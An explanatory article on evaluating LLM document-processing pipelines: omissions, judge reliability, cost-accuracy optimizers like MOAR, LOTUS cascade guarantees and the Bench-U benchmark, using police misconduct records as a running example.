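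Omissions are probably the most common error in this kind of work. *Improving LLM-driven information extraction* (Ibrahim and Passmore, 2024) tested models on a similar task, finding officers' names in wrongful conviction files from New Orleans. Among the models that read the extracted text one page at a time, recall ranged from 0.69 for an open model to 0.93 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even the best of these missed 7% of the names, and names are easier to find than acts of misconduct. In medicine, clinicians who reviewed 147 AI-written chart summaries flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026, *OmitEHR*).

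Tarak Shah, who worked on both the California database and the DocETL paper, had already faced this problem in New Orleans. In Ibrahim and Shah's *Using large language models for structured information extraction*, the two explain that they could later filter out false names by checking them against a state database of officers, but could not recover an officer whom the model had missed. They therefore scored their system with F-beta, a version of F1 that can favor recall:

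F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 2, recall counts twice as heavily as precision. The journalist's list from the police file, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, scores 0.63. Swapping the two values would raise the score to 0.71 but leave F1 at 0.67. The team behind the public California database put precision first instead. Either choice requires an answer key for at least a sample.

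The project later built an answer key. Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records* describes hand-built samples of cases from every year and every type of agency, which staff use to check the models. Staff also review every case that a model flags as misconduct, but this cannot catch the cases it fails to flag. To find missing files, the team compares the collection with incidents that agencies reported to the state Department of Justice, and it has identified thousands of additional cases. Agencies were responsible for most of those gaps, but any list made independently of a model could expose the model's omissions in the same way.

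Comparing two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many entries both missed. HRDAG uses overlapping datasets this way to estimate unreported incidents. Suppose one pipeline finds 80 officers, another finds 70, and 56 appear on both lists. If the pipelines miss officers independently, the total is about 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. The two lists together contain 94, so about six are missing from both. Shankar and colleagues had lists from four pipelines, but all four ran on the same model and probably missed many of the same officers. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

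### Asking a model what is missing

A simpler approach would be to have the model judge read the document and the summary and report anything left out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes. They made 500 pairs of notes from doctor-patient conversations, each with a clean note and a copy that had one fact removed, added or altered. A judge read the conversation and scored both notes.

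Across eight designs, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50%. The results were even worse when there was no clean copy for comparison, as in real use. The best of the designs that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones.

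Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. They instead had the model list the facts in the conversation, then look for each one in the note. Two versions of this method flagged 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of the clean notes. This is much better, but both versions still missed most of the omissions. The eight designs also ran without any reasoning before the answer. A Gemini judge, whose reasoning could not be turned off, flagged about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, so newer models that reason for longer may do better. Fox works at Composo, and the company's production judge was close to chance on omissions, at 52%.

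For the police files, the equivalent would be to list every officer named in a document, then check for each one whether the document accuses that officer of anything and whether the output includes the accusation. This would still miss any officer left off the list, but finding names is the easier part of the task.

Lin, Welch and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes clinicians would cover in their own summaries, instead of asking a model to judge what matters. A language model then checks whether a new summary covers the highest-ranked sentences. For each of 25 AI-written summaries, two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions from this system and the ten most likely from a system that relied on a model judge throughout. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten from the trained system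 and 3.3 from the other. The method needs a large archive of human-written summaries, which a newsroom may not have.

### What 96% agreement means

Shankar and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, the same model that wrote the summaries, to grade more than 1,500 of them. To check its grades, one of the researchers graded a random sample by hand. The sample had 100 outputs for names, 100 for dates and locations, and only 50 for descriptions, because the summaries were long and often graphic and took several hours to read. The model and the researcher agreed on 96% of the names, 97% of the dates and locations, and 92% of the descriptions.

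Some of this agreement is due to chance because most outputs passed, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If the samples' pass rates matched the average across the four pipelines, kappa would be roughly 0.81 for names, 0.93 for dates and locations, and 0.81 for descriptions. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), two judges agreed on 95.4% of answers, slightly less often than the police judge and the researcher agreed on names. Their kappa of 0.90 was still higher than the one for names because they were less likely to agree by chance.

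Neither figure shows whether the judge passed bad output or failed good output. The judge and the researcher disagreed on four of 100 names. If the researcher failed 12 names and the judge passed four of them, the judge caught only two-thirds of the bad names. If the judge instead failed four good names, it caught all 12 bad ones.

The sample is also small, and only one person graded it. For the descriptions, the 95% confidence interval around 92% runs from about 81% to 97%. The word "extensively" is open to interpretation, and a second person's grades would have shown how much the results depend on who reads it. Graders often differ on questions like this. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models rate the importance of the same medical facts, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.18. Kappa was 0.66 when models followed a written set of rules, but that test used a different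 pair of models and more facts.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding a different kind of judge helps less than expected, because the judges share many mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three ordinary language models with Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. They expected the two kinds of model to make different mistakes. On 5,003 judgments that people had also made, the language models repeated 96% of the mistakes that Jev was most confident about, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

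On rating scales, the judges also agreed more with each other than with the human raters in all seven datasets. The instructions may explain some of this, because the judges received criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had written, while the raters had used the original ones. But other research has found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine judges provides about as much independent information as two.

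According to the paper, gpt-4o-mini ran the pipelines in the police study, acted as the optimizer's validation agent and graded the finished summaries. A summary style that the model wrongly approves of could therefore help a plan get chosen and then raise that plan's score. The hand-graded sample limits how large this effect can be on the three criteria, but it does not protect against an error that none of them covers.

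### Criteria that change during grading

People often don't know what they want from a summary until they have read some bad ones. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied this with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each. Users mark sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match their marks. Nine people who build software with language models tried it. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some went back and changed earlier marks.

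*How to Process Documents at Scale with LLMs* (hamel.dev, 2025) describes users who had a model extract the names of people and organizations from tweets, with a rule against hashtags. When the output kept including #ColinKaepernick, the name of a famous football player, some of them decided they wanted it and changed the rule to allow hashtags for notable names.

Such changes usually improve the criteria, but they make scores hard to compare. Pass rates from Monday and Friday may measure different things, and a rule written after reading one system's output may favor that system. The safest procedure is to settle the wording, grade every system's output again under the final version, and use held-out documents for the published score. The DocETL paper doesn't say whether the criterion on dates and locations came before or after the summaries that lacked them.

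People who write criteria while reading output also tend to focus on what the output contains. Someone who reads only the summaries will notice a vague description but has no reason to suspect that an officer was left out. DocWrangler, a later tool from the DocETL group, therefore shows each output next to its source document.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If a sample of hand-graded outputs shows how often the judge errs in each direction, a short calculation can remove the resulting bias from its pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The observed pass rate combines good outputs that pass with bad ones that slip through:

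observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take an observed pass rate of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85:

true rate = (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.80 ≈ 0.81

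Out of 1,000 summaries, about 812 are good, and the judge passes 772 of them. It also passes 28 of the 188 bad ones, for a total of 800. The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but they don't at other pass rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates low true pass rates and understates high ones. This judge switches from overstating to understating at a true pass rate of 0.75.

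The judge's real sensitivity and specificity are unknown, because Shankar and colleagues published only its overall agreement with a person, which was 92%. If they were 0.95 and 0.85, the judge would agree with a person on about 93% of summaries from the chosen police plan, which scored exactly 0.80 on extensive descriptions. Correcting for those error rates would lower the baseline's score from 0.42 to 0.34 and widen the gap between the two pipelines from 38 points to about 47.

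These corrected rates are imprecise because only 50 outputs were graded by hand. If 34 of the 50 were good and 16 bad, the interval formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of about 11 points for the chosen plan and 17 for the baseline, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of summaries. Most of the baseline's uncertainty comes from the small number of bad examples. Lee and colleagues recommend grading about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to grade more of.

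*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The correction matters most when similar pairs are rare. If the model called 5% of pairs similar, the true share would be about 2%, because most of the 5% would be false alarms.

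The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, assuming they were the same throughout. In the police study, that assumption would be riskier. If the judge is more lenient toward long summaries, and one pipeline writes longer ones, the correction will be wrong for both, so each pipeline needs its own hand-graded sample. An alternative, PPI++, starts from the pass rate that people gave the sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and its pass rate on the sample. It can be more precise, but Lee and colleagues show that methods of this type can be biased when the sample doesn't resemble the rest.

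Correction can't make up for a judge that hardly distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. For the omission judge that flagged 8.3% of the flawed notes and 6.5% of the clean ones, the denominator is 0.018, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become an error of about 56 points in the corrected rate. With the better of the two fact-listing methods, the error would be about three points.

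People can measure recall directly by reading a random sample of the files and checking which officers the model missed. Twenty documents of average length total about 190,000 words, which would take 12 to 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

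## MOAR: searching for pipelines that are both accurate and cheap

In the police experiment, DocETL's optimizer chose a pipeline that averaged 0.86 on the three criteria and cost $1.35 to run. Another candidate averaged 0.85 and cost $0.55, but the optimizer compares plans only on quality. MOAR (Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites), the newer DocETL optimizer that led the contract and drug-reaction tests, optimizes for both accuracy and cost. Wei and colleagues, from the University of Washington, UC Berkeley and Google, released it in December 2025 and revised the paper in 2026.

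MOAR returns several pipelines because it looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of pipelines that no other pipeline beats on accuracy at the same or a lower cost. The police pipelines that scored 0.85 and 0.86 are both on the frontier. The second cost 80 cents more, and the user decides whether the extra 0.01 is worth it. The baseline is not on the frontier, because it cost more than either and averaged only 0.64.

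### Why the best first step depends on the next one

Wei and colleagues take their main example from a public defender's office in a large California city. Its clients received longer sentences because of "enhancement factors", such as threatening someone with a firearm. The defenders want to find evidence of eight such factors in tens of thousands of pages of police reports and trial transcripts, then compare it with what the court charged.

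The best choice of map depends on the reduce that follows it. Suppose a pipeline has one map for each factor and a reduce that merges the evidence. A map that copies only the sentence about a gun may score better on its own, because it returns little irrelevant text. But a map that copies the whole paragraph may lead to a better final list, because the reduce can use the context to recognize duplicates and drop false alarms.

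In an ordinary database, the choice of method never changes the result, so the database can find the most efficient method for each part of a query and combine them. ABACUS, the optimizer for Palimpzest, works similarly. It tries different versions of each operator on sample documents, gives more samples to the promising ones, and builds the full plan from the results. A version may use another model, merge several models' answers, or add a call that criticizes and revises the first answer. Users can also limit cost or running time, as *Abacus* describes.

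LOTUS only makes the user's own operators cheaper, so the user has to write an accurate pipeline first. DocETL's original optimizer restructures the pipeline but finalizes each step before moving on to later ones, whereas MOAR scores only complete pipelines.

### Replacing model calls with code

MOAR keeps DocETL's 13 directives and adds 18. Most of the old ones raise accuracy by adding model calls, which cost money. Most of the new ones remove calls or shorten the text the model receives. The table describes some of them.

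| New directive | How it works |
|---|---|
| Fuse a map and a filter | One call does the map's task and answers the filter's yes-or-no question, and code then drops the documents that fail |
| Replace an operator with code | A generated Python program does the whole step without a model |
| Compress with code | A program picks out the relevant passages, for example with 50 to 100 variations of "firearm", and the model receives only those |
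| Keep the head and tail | The model receives only the first and last words of each document |
| Sample chunks | After a split, a keyword or similarity search selects the chunks worth processing |
| Add cheap filters first | Code or a small model discards obvious rejects before the expensive filter runs |
| Extract by line number | The model answers with ranges such as "lines 45–67", and code copies out those lines |
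| Substitute the model | Another model runs the same prompt |

Extracting by line number also prevents the errors agents made with the clinical trial protocols, where they altered numbers and comparisons while copying criteria. The model no longer copies the text, so it writes far fewer tokens. Other new directives make a prompt more specific or add examples to it, and one lets the agent make any change.

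Any of the shortening directives can lose information. A keyword program will miss a witness who calls a pistol "the nine", and a search that keeps 20 chunks may drop the one with page 212. Wei and colleagues can check that a rewritten pipeline still returns the right fields, but have no formal way to check that it still does the same task. MOAR therefore runs every rewritten pipeline on sample documents and scores the output.

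A GPT-5 agent chooses the directives and fills in the details. It had trouble choosing when its prompt contained the full specifications of more than 30 directives, much as gpt-4o-mini struggled with 41 clause types in one prompt. The agent now starts with a short description of each directive and loads the full text only after choosing one.

### How the search works

MOAR organizes the pipelines in a tree. The user's pipeline is the root, and every other pipeline differs from its parent by one rewrite. In the paper's tests, MOAR could score only 40 pipelines per task, running each one on 40 documents.

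The search begins by running the user's pipeline with each of 11 models, which takes more than a quarter of the budget. The agent then rewrites each version on the frontier in two ways, one to raise accuracy and one to cut cost. After that, MOAR repeatedly picks a pipeline from the tree, has the agent rewrite it, scores the result and adds it to the tree.

The choice of which pipeline to rewrite depends on how much each one improves the frontier:

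gain = accuracy of the pipeline − best accuracy of any other pipeline at the same or a lower cost

Suppose the tree has one pipeline that costs $1 and scores 0.60 on accuracy, and another that costs $3 and scores 0.70. A new pipeline costs $2 and scores 0.68. The best alternative for $2 or less scores 0.60, so the new pipeline's gain is 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08. Adding it also reduces the gain of the $3 pipeline from 0.10 to 0.02. If a fourth pipeline cost $2.50 and scored 0.65, its gain would be −0.03, because the $2 pipeline is both cheaper and more accurate.

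MOAR combines these gains into a utility score:

utility = (own gain + gains of all descendants) / n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is one plus the number of the pipeline's descendants, and N is the same count for its parent. The first term is the average gain in that branch of the tree. The second term, which encourages exploration, is large when the search has tried a branch less often than its neighbors. If the $2 pipeline has two descendants with gains of 0.03 and −0.02, and its parent's count is 10, then

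utility = 0.09 / 3 + √(2 ln 10 / 3) = 0.03 + 1.24 = 1.27

A sibling with a gain of −0.05 and no descendants would have a utility of −0.05 + 2.15 = 2.10, so the search would choose it even though its gain is lower. Gains are usually a few hundredths, while the exploration term is above 1 for a branch with few visits. Early in the search, gains therefore affect the choice mainly between branches with similar numbers of visits.

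MOAR also limits how many children each pipeline may have. A pipeline with a count of four can have at most three children, and it can have a fourth once its count reaches nine. This stops the search from using the whole budget on variants of one pipeline and makes it try longer sequences of rewrites. If the chosen pipeline ranks in the top half for accuracy, MOAR instructs the agent to cut its cost. Otherwise, it instructs the agent to raise the pipeline's accuracy.

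Depending on the task, 56 to 79% of the pipelines neither reached the final frontier nor led to one that did. About a third of the most accurate pipelines appeared in the last 10 of the 40 evaluations. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the search keeps exploring, but it also suggests that a larger budget would have found better pipelines.

### Four tasks besides contracts and drug reactions

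Wei and colleagues tested MOAR on six tasks, each with 40 documents for tuning and 100 held-out documents for the final score. The contract and drug-reaction results appear in the sections on those benchmarks. The table gives each system's best held-out score on the other four tasks.

| Task | Original DocETL | LOTUS | ABACUS | Simple agent | MOAR without search | MOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
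| Game reviews | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.683 | 0.467 | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Paranormal case files (places per event type) | 5.3 | 3.0 | – | 7.2 | 4.1 | 37.3 |
| Medical notes | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.536 | 0.726 | 0.755 | 0.742 |
| Sustainability reports | 0.632 | 0.516 | – | 0.543 | 0.560 | 0.646 |

The simple agent is GPT-5 with access to sample documents, DocETL's documentation and a tool that runs a pipeline and reports its score. "MOAR without search" is the same agent with descriptions of the 18 new directives.

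The game-review task comes from the DocETL paper, and its score averages the measures for invented reviews, sentiment and order. MOAR has a clear lead, though ABACUS ran with only a quarter of its normal sample budget because it crashed after about four hours with the full one. Wei and colleagues also ran MOAR's search with only the 13 old directives, and on this task that version found a more accurate pipeline than the full version. The pipeline combined a different model with gleaning. The full version could have made the same two changes but never tried them together, so a search of 40 pipelines can miss a fairly simple improvement.

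On the paranormal case files, MOAR changed the first map to extract the places along with the event type, so the reduce only had to merge short lists. The original experiment did not test this obvious alternative. MOAR led by 37.3 to 7.2, but the measure is the average number of distinct places per event type, which depends heavily on how broad the types are. A pipeline that finds 200 places averages 5 places per type if it sorts them into 40 types, but 40 places per type if it sorts them into 5. The measure also doesn't penalize wrong places. Wei and colleagues give the average file length as 7,351 words, about ten times the figure in the DocETL paper, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

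The medical notes average only 147 words. The pipeline has to decide whether a note contains a medical error, find the sentence with the error and correct it. The agent without search scored 0.755 and MOAR 0.742. This difference is too small to mean much on 100 notes, but the search brought no visible benefit. Splitting or shortening notes this short gains little. The simple agent scored 0.726 by rewriting the prompt and switching to GPT-5.

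The sustainability task starts with company reports that average about 39,000 words. The pipeline keeps only the sustainability reports, assigns each company to an economic sector, and writes a summary of each sector that lists each company's main initiatives. The score covers only the sectors and the company names, so an invented carbon target would not lower it. MOAR beat the original DocETL optimizer by just 0.014.

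Optimization costs varied much more than the scores.

| Task | Original DocETL | ABACUS | Simple agent | MOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | $6.60 | $28.80 | $0.29 | $57.30 |
| Paranormal case files | $1.84 | – | $0.24 | $35.40 |
| Medical notes | $0.01 | $4.59 | $0.27 | $16.70 |
| Sustainability reports | $43.70 | – | $2.59 | $79.20 |

Whether the search is worth its cost depends on the size of the collection. MOAR's most accurate pipeline for medical notes costs about 1.9 cents per note, so the $16.70 search costs as much as processing nearly 900 notes. Running the pipeline on a million sustainability reports would cost about $7,500, and the search would add about 1%.

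Users can also expect lower scores on new documents than during tuning. Across the six tasks, MOAR's frontier pipelines scored an average of 4.7 points lower on the held-out documents than on the tuning documents, with drops of 9.1 points for medical notes and 9.7 for sustainability reports. A drop is normal when a system tries 40 pipelines on 40 documents and keeps the best, because some of them score well by chance. The held-out scores in the table avoid most of this problem, but they may still favor MOAR slightly. It returned between three and 11 pipelines per task, while LOTUS and the original DocETL optimizer returned one each, and the best of several is likely to score higher by chance alone.

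### The 27% gain over ABACUS

The abstract reports that MOAR is 27% more accurate than ABACUS "across six workloads". ABACUS ran on only four of them, because Palimpzest had no model-run reduce operator in October 2025, when Wei and colleagues were writing. The average also has five entries, because they tried two ABACUS pipelines on the drug reactions and counted both. In the order of contracts, game reviews, the two drug-reaction pipelines and medical notes, the relative gains are

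(9.8 + 17.7 + 42.3 + 25.0 + 38.4) / 5 ≈ 27%

The 42.3 comes from the weaker of the two drug-reaction pipelines. Anyone choosing between MOAR and ABACUS would compare MOAR with the better one:

(9.8 + 17.7 + 25.0 + 38.4) / 4 ≈ 23%

This is still a substantial lead, and it holds on each of the four tasks, by between 7 and 21 points.

MOAR reportedly matches ABACUS's best accuracy at 55% of the cost on average, but none of the four tasks is close to that average. MOAR cost 29% as much as ABACUS on contracts, 0.3% on game reviews and 4.6% on medical notes, but 184% on drug reactions.

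The paper also reports that MOAR's optimization cost is 2.11 times ABACUS's on average. That average matches the cost table only if the drug-reaction entry is the weaker ABACUS pipeline, which cost $93.20 to optimize. The better ABACUS pipeline cost $6.26 to optimize, and MOAR's optimization cost $188 on the same task. With the better pipeline, the average ratio is about nine.

A single task can also dominate these averages. MOAR's average gain over the simple agent is 94%, but it falls to about 30% when the task on paranormal case files is excluded.

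### Better model or better pipeline

MOAR changes the model and the structure of the pipeline at the same time, so its scores don't show which change helped. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues ran the user's original pipeline with every model in the pool. On contracts, drug reactions and medical notes, the best of these runs came within five points of MOAR. On the other three tasks, MOAR scored 1.3 to 8.6 times as high as the best run.

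Switching to a better model was nearly enough when one call could handle one document and return a short answer. Restructuring the pipeline mattered more when the documents were very long, as with the game reviews, or when the pipeline had to combine information from many documents, as with the case files and the sustainability reports. The sustainability task is the best evidence that the pipeline can matter more than the model. The original pipeline scored at most about 0.50 with any of the 11 models, including GPT-5, while the original DocETL optimizer reached 0.632 with gpt-4o-mini alone.

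Rewriting pipelines also saved money on tasks where it added little accuracy. On four tasks, MOAR matched the best single-model result at 0.9% to 43.5% of its cost. It was also cheaper on drug reactions and medical notes, but by less. Many of MOAR's best pipelines gave a small model less to do. Wei and colleagues examined 29 of them, all of which changed the model and at least one other part of the pipeline. Of these, 79% shortened the text before a model received it, and 48% used code written by the agent. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models in the pool, was the most common choice, at 41%.

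Some of the systems compared with MOAR had access to fewer models and no labeled answers. The original DocETL optimizer had no labels and could use only gpt-4o-mini, so MOAR's average gain of 131% over it combines the effects of labels, better models, new directives and a new search. LOTUS isn't designed to raise accuracy, so its scores mostly reflect how well the user's first pipeline works. ABACUS is the fairest comparison because it could use the labels and all the models.

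The results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. A single call to a newer model would probably close more of the accuracy gap on tasks like the medical notes. The cost comparison might not change much, because MOAR can use the newer models too, including the small ones.

### What a guarantee promises

MOAR does not guarantee that its pipelines will be as accurate on new documents as they were during tuning. LOTUS offers a guarantee for some operators, but it covers something different.

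The guarantee matters most for filters on large collections. Kang estimates that running a commercial language model over all of Wikipedia would cost about $300,000, at the prices of a few years ago. A cascade reduces such costs by letting a cheap model decide the easy cases and sending the rest to an expensive one. *Semantic Operators* describes how LOTUS does this:

1. The user sets a target for precision, a target for recall and an acceptable chance of missing them.
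2. The cheap model answers the yes-or-no question for every document. The probability it gives to "true" becomes the document's score.
3. The expensive model answers the same question for a sample of the documents.
4. LOTUS compares the two sets of answers and sets an upper and a lower threshold.
5. Documents above the upper threshold pass and documents below the lower one fail. The expensive model decides the ones in between.

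The targets are relative to what LOTUS calls the gold algorithm, which for a filter means running the expensive model on every document. LOTUS therefore guarantees only a level of agreement with the expensive model, which may itself be wrong.

Suppose 200 documents in a police collection describe misconduct. The expensive model accepts 200 documents, but 40 of them are wrong, so it finds 160 of the real cases and its true recall is 80%. A cascade with exactly 95% precision and 95% recall against this model also accepts 200 documents, 190 of which the model accepted. If the ten it drops were all correct and the ten it adds are all wrong, it finds 150 real cases. If the reverse is true, it finds 170. The cascade meets its guarantee either way, but its true recall could be anywhere from 75% to 85%.

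The distinction matters little when the expensive model is accurate. On a fact-checking task with 1,000 claims, cascades made the LOTUS pipeline 1.7 times as fast and lowered its accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.0%. The paper describes the optimized version as 99.8% as accurate as the original, which is true, but a reader could easily mistake that figure for the share of claims the pipeline judged correctly.

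Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, give a clear case where agreement with a strong model is a poor substitute for being right. They asked two models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whether each of 489 legal documents contained a promise not to sue or not to challenge intellectual property rights. Gemma answered yes for 47% of the documents and Qwen for 19%, so the models must have disagreed on at least 28%, and at least one of them was wrong about many documents. A cascade could still meet a 95% target for agreement with either model.

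### Whether the guarantees hold

LOTUS also often fails to meet the accuracy guarantee it does offer. Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, audited several cascade methods on 42 benchmarks, with 1,000 trials of each method per setting. They asked for 95% precision and recall, with at most a 5% chance of missing either target. LOTUS's failure rate was significantly above 5% on 90.5% of the benchmarks. The lower of its precision and recall had a median of 0.60 and fell to 0.19 in the worst case.

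Marchant and colleagues blame two main errors in LOTUS and similar methods. One is testing many thresholds without correcting for the number of tries, so some pass by luck. The other is relying on statistical approximations that fail when few documents qualify. They present their own method in the same paper, which gives them a reason to find fault with the others. But BARGAIN, from the Berkeley group behind DocETL, also had no confirmed failures in the audit.

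Hou and colleagues, who were not promoting a method of their own, got a much more favorable result. In their tests, LOTUS met a 95% target in 98.2% of runs, and its failures were concentrated on the legal documents. But that target was for overall accuracy, which LOTUS doesn't support without the changes they made, and which is much easier to achieve than precision and recall. If only 5% of the documents qualify, a filter that rejects everything is 95% accurate and finds nothing. Every document that goes to the expensive model also counts as correct, so if the cheap model decides half of the documents and agrees with the expensive one on 90% of those, overall accuracy is already 95%. A journalist searching for rare misconduct cases needs precision and recall, so the audit by Marchant and colleagues is the better guide.

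Cascades that reliably meet their targets save much less money. On 1,000 court documents, LOTUS sent 22% to the expensive model but missed its targets too often. The method from Marchant and colleagues sent 80%, and BARGAIN sent 94%.

MOAR can add its own cascade by putting cheap filters in front of an expensive one. It scores the whole pipeline on the sample documents, without setting a statistical target. If the user supplies an answer key, the score measures how often the pipeline is right, but if a model acts as judge, it measures only how often that model accepts the pipeline's output.

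## Bench-U: comparing systems on a shared hand-built database

In most of the comparisons so far, one system's developers ran all the others on a few tasks they chose themselves. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead built a large shared benchmark, Bench-U, for *Unstructured Data Analysis Using LLMs*. They turned six document collections into database tables by hand, wrote 608 queries and ran seven systems on them. Ordinary database software can compute the correct answer to any query from these tables, so systems that take Python code and systems that take SQL, the standard database query language, can be tested on the same questions.

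The group still has a stake in the result. Seven of its 14 members also wrote *QUEST* (2025), which describes one of the seven systems compared, and one of those members, Lei Cao, also helped write the Palimpzest paper.

### Half an hour per document

| Collection | Documents | Average tokens | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and their paintings | 1,000 | 789 | 19 |
| Computer science papers | 200 | 29,951 | 26 |
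| Basketball players and teams | 225 | 8,047 | 28 |
| Australian court cases | 566 | 5,609 | 19 |
| Company financial reports | 100 | 130,633 | 30 |
| Healthcare web pages | 100,000 | 10,649 | 51 |

Thirty graduate students spent 4,110 hours filling in the tables. Several language models first picked out the passages likely to contain each value. A student read those passages, chose the value, and turned to the whole document only if the passages didn't have it. This was unavoidable for the financial reports, which would each take about six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. But if the passages contained last year's profit and not this year's, the student had little reason to look further. (The 2025 preprint by Deng and colleagues reported more than 10,000 hours for a smaller version with five collections, so at least one of the counts is probably loose.)

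A model picked out 6,100 healthcare pages about diseases, drugs or medical institutions. Students labeled only those, and the other 93,900 count as blank. If the model missed a page about a drug, a system that finds it loses points.

To check the labels, three people independently labeled the same 191 documents. Pairs agreed on 88% of values in the finance and healthcare collections and 98% in the basketball collection. These figures include chance agreement, which is considerable for fields with few possible values, such as a painting's tone, which has three. If annotators err independently and never make the same mistake, 88% agreement means that each is right about 94% of the time, since 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.88. A row of four values in the answer key would then be fully correct only about 77% of the time. The best system scored 0.39 on the financial reports, so errors in the answer key probably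 explain a minor part of the shortfall.

### How one wrong value spreads

When a query returns a table, Bench-U calculates precision, recall and F1 over its rows. A model judge decides whether two values mean the same thing, such as "Lakers" and "Los Angeles Lakers". A minimum or maximum has to match exactly. For a sum, count or average,

score = 1 − min(1, |returned − correct| / the smaller of the two)

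A total that is twice or half the correct one therefore scores zero. If the query asks for a total per group, the score is the average over the groups.

Suppose a journalist wants to query five police misconduct cases, and the correct table is this:

| Case | Agency | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northfield | $40,000 |
| 2 | Northfield | $60,000 |
| 3 | Eastbrook | $50,000 |
| 4 | Eastbrook | $100,000 |
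| 5 | Westlake | $250,000 |

A system extracts everything correctly except that it puts case 4 under Northfield.

A filter for Eastbrook's cases should return cases 3 and 4 but returns only case 3, so its F1 is 0.67. A filter for payouts above $75,000 still returns the correct two cases.

A join combines rows from two tables when the rows share a value. Suppose a second table lists four inspection reports on Northfield, three on Eastbrook and one on Westlake, and the query pairs each case with every report on its agency. The correct answer has 15 pairs. The one wrong value adds four false pairs and removes three real ones, so the system returns 16 pairs, of which 12 are correct. F1 is 2 × 12 / (16 + 15) = 0.77.

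The sum of payouts per agency scores worse. Northfield gets $200,000 instead of $100,000 and Eastbrook gets $50,000 instead of $150,000, so both score zero. Only Westlake is right, which makes the overall score 0.33. The sum of all payouts is still $500,000 and scores 1.

A wrong number can distort a sum without affecting a join. If the system dropped a zero from Westlake's payout, the join would still find all 15 pairs, but the sum of all payouts would fall to $275,000 and score 0.18.

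Scores also depend on the formula. *SemBench* (Lao, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of similar systems, scores a total as 1 / (1 + relative error). With that formula, the three totals per agency would score 0.70 on average instead of 0.33.

Inconsistent names, like "Officer Smith" and "J. Smith" in the police files, cause similar errors, because a plain database join misses the match and a sum splits one group in two. *QuWARTS* (Mazumder, Cho and Fariha, 2026) therefore presents a system that standardizes names before building the tables. Random errors in a large collection may partly cancel in an average, but Kang warns that model errors can be related to the thing being measured. If a model misses payouts mainly in the longest files, and those files have the largest payouts, more data won't correct the average.

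A query that uses more values has more chances to go wrong. This may be why the 2025 preprint reports F1 scores of around 0.85 for plain extraction on the art and basketball collections, while the best published scores across all query types are 0.58 and 0.70. The questions changed between the two versions, so the comparison is rough.

### Accuracy and cost

All seven systems ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table gives the average accuracy for six of them and, in parentheses, the number of tokens per document and query in thousands.

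| System | Art | Papers | Basketball | Court cases | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palimpzest | 0.58 (2.0) | 0.56 (27) | 0.69 (9.2) | 0.52 (8.8) | 0.39 (176) | 0.24 (15) |
| LOTUS | 0.57 (2.5) | 0.55 (34) | 0.68 (12) | 0.51 (12) | 0.38 (257) | 0.22 (22) |
| DocETL | 0.45 (6.6) | 0.45 (41) | 0.70 (54) | 0.51 (93) | 0.29 (501) | 0.21 (149) |
| QUEST | 0.44 (2.1) | 0.44 (11) | 0.66 (3.8) | 0.45 (6.2) | 0.35 (33) | 0.27 (7.1) |
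| ZenDB | 0.44 (2.7) | 0.45 (18) | 0.65 (6.7) | 0.44 (15) | 0.35 (41) | 0.22 (15) |
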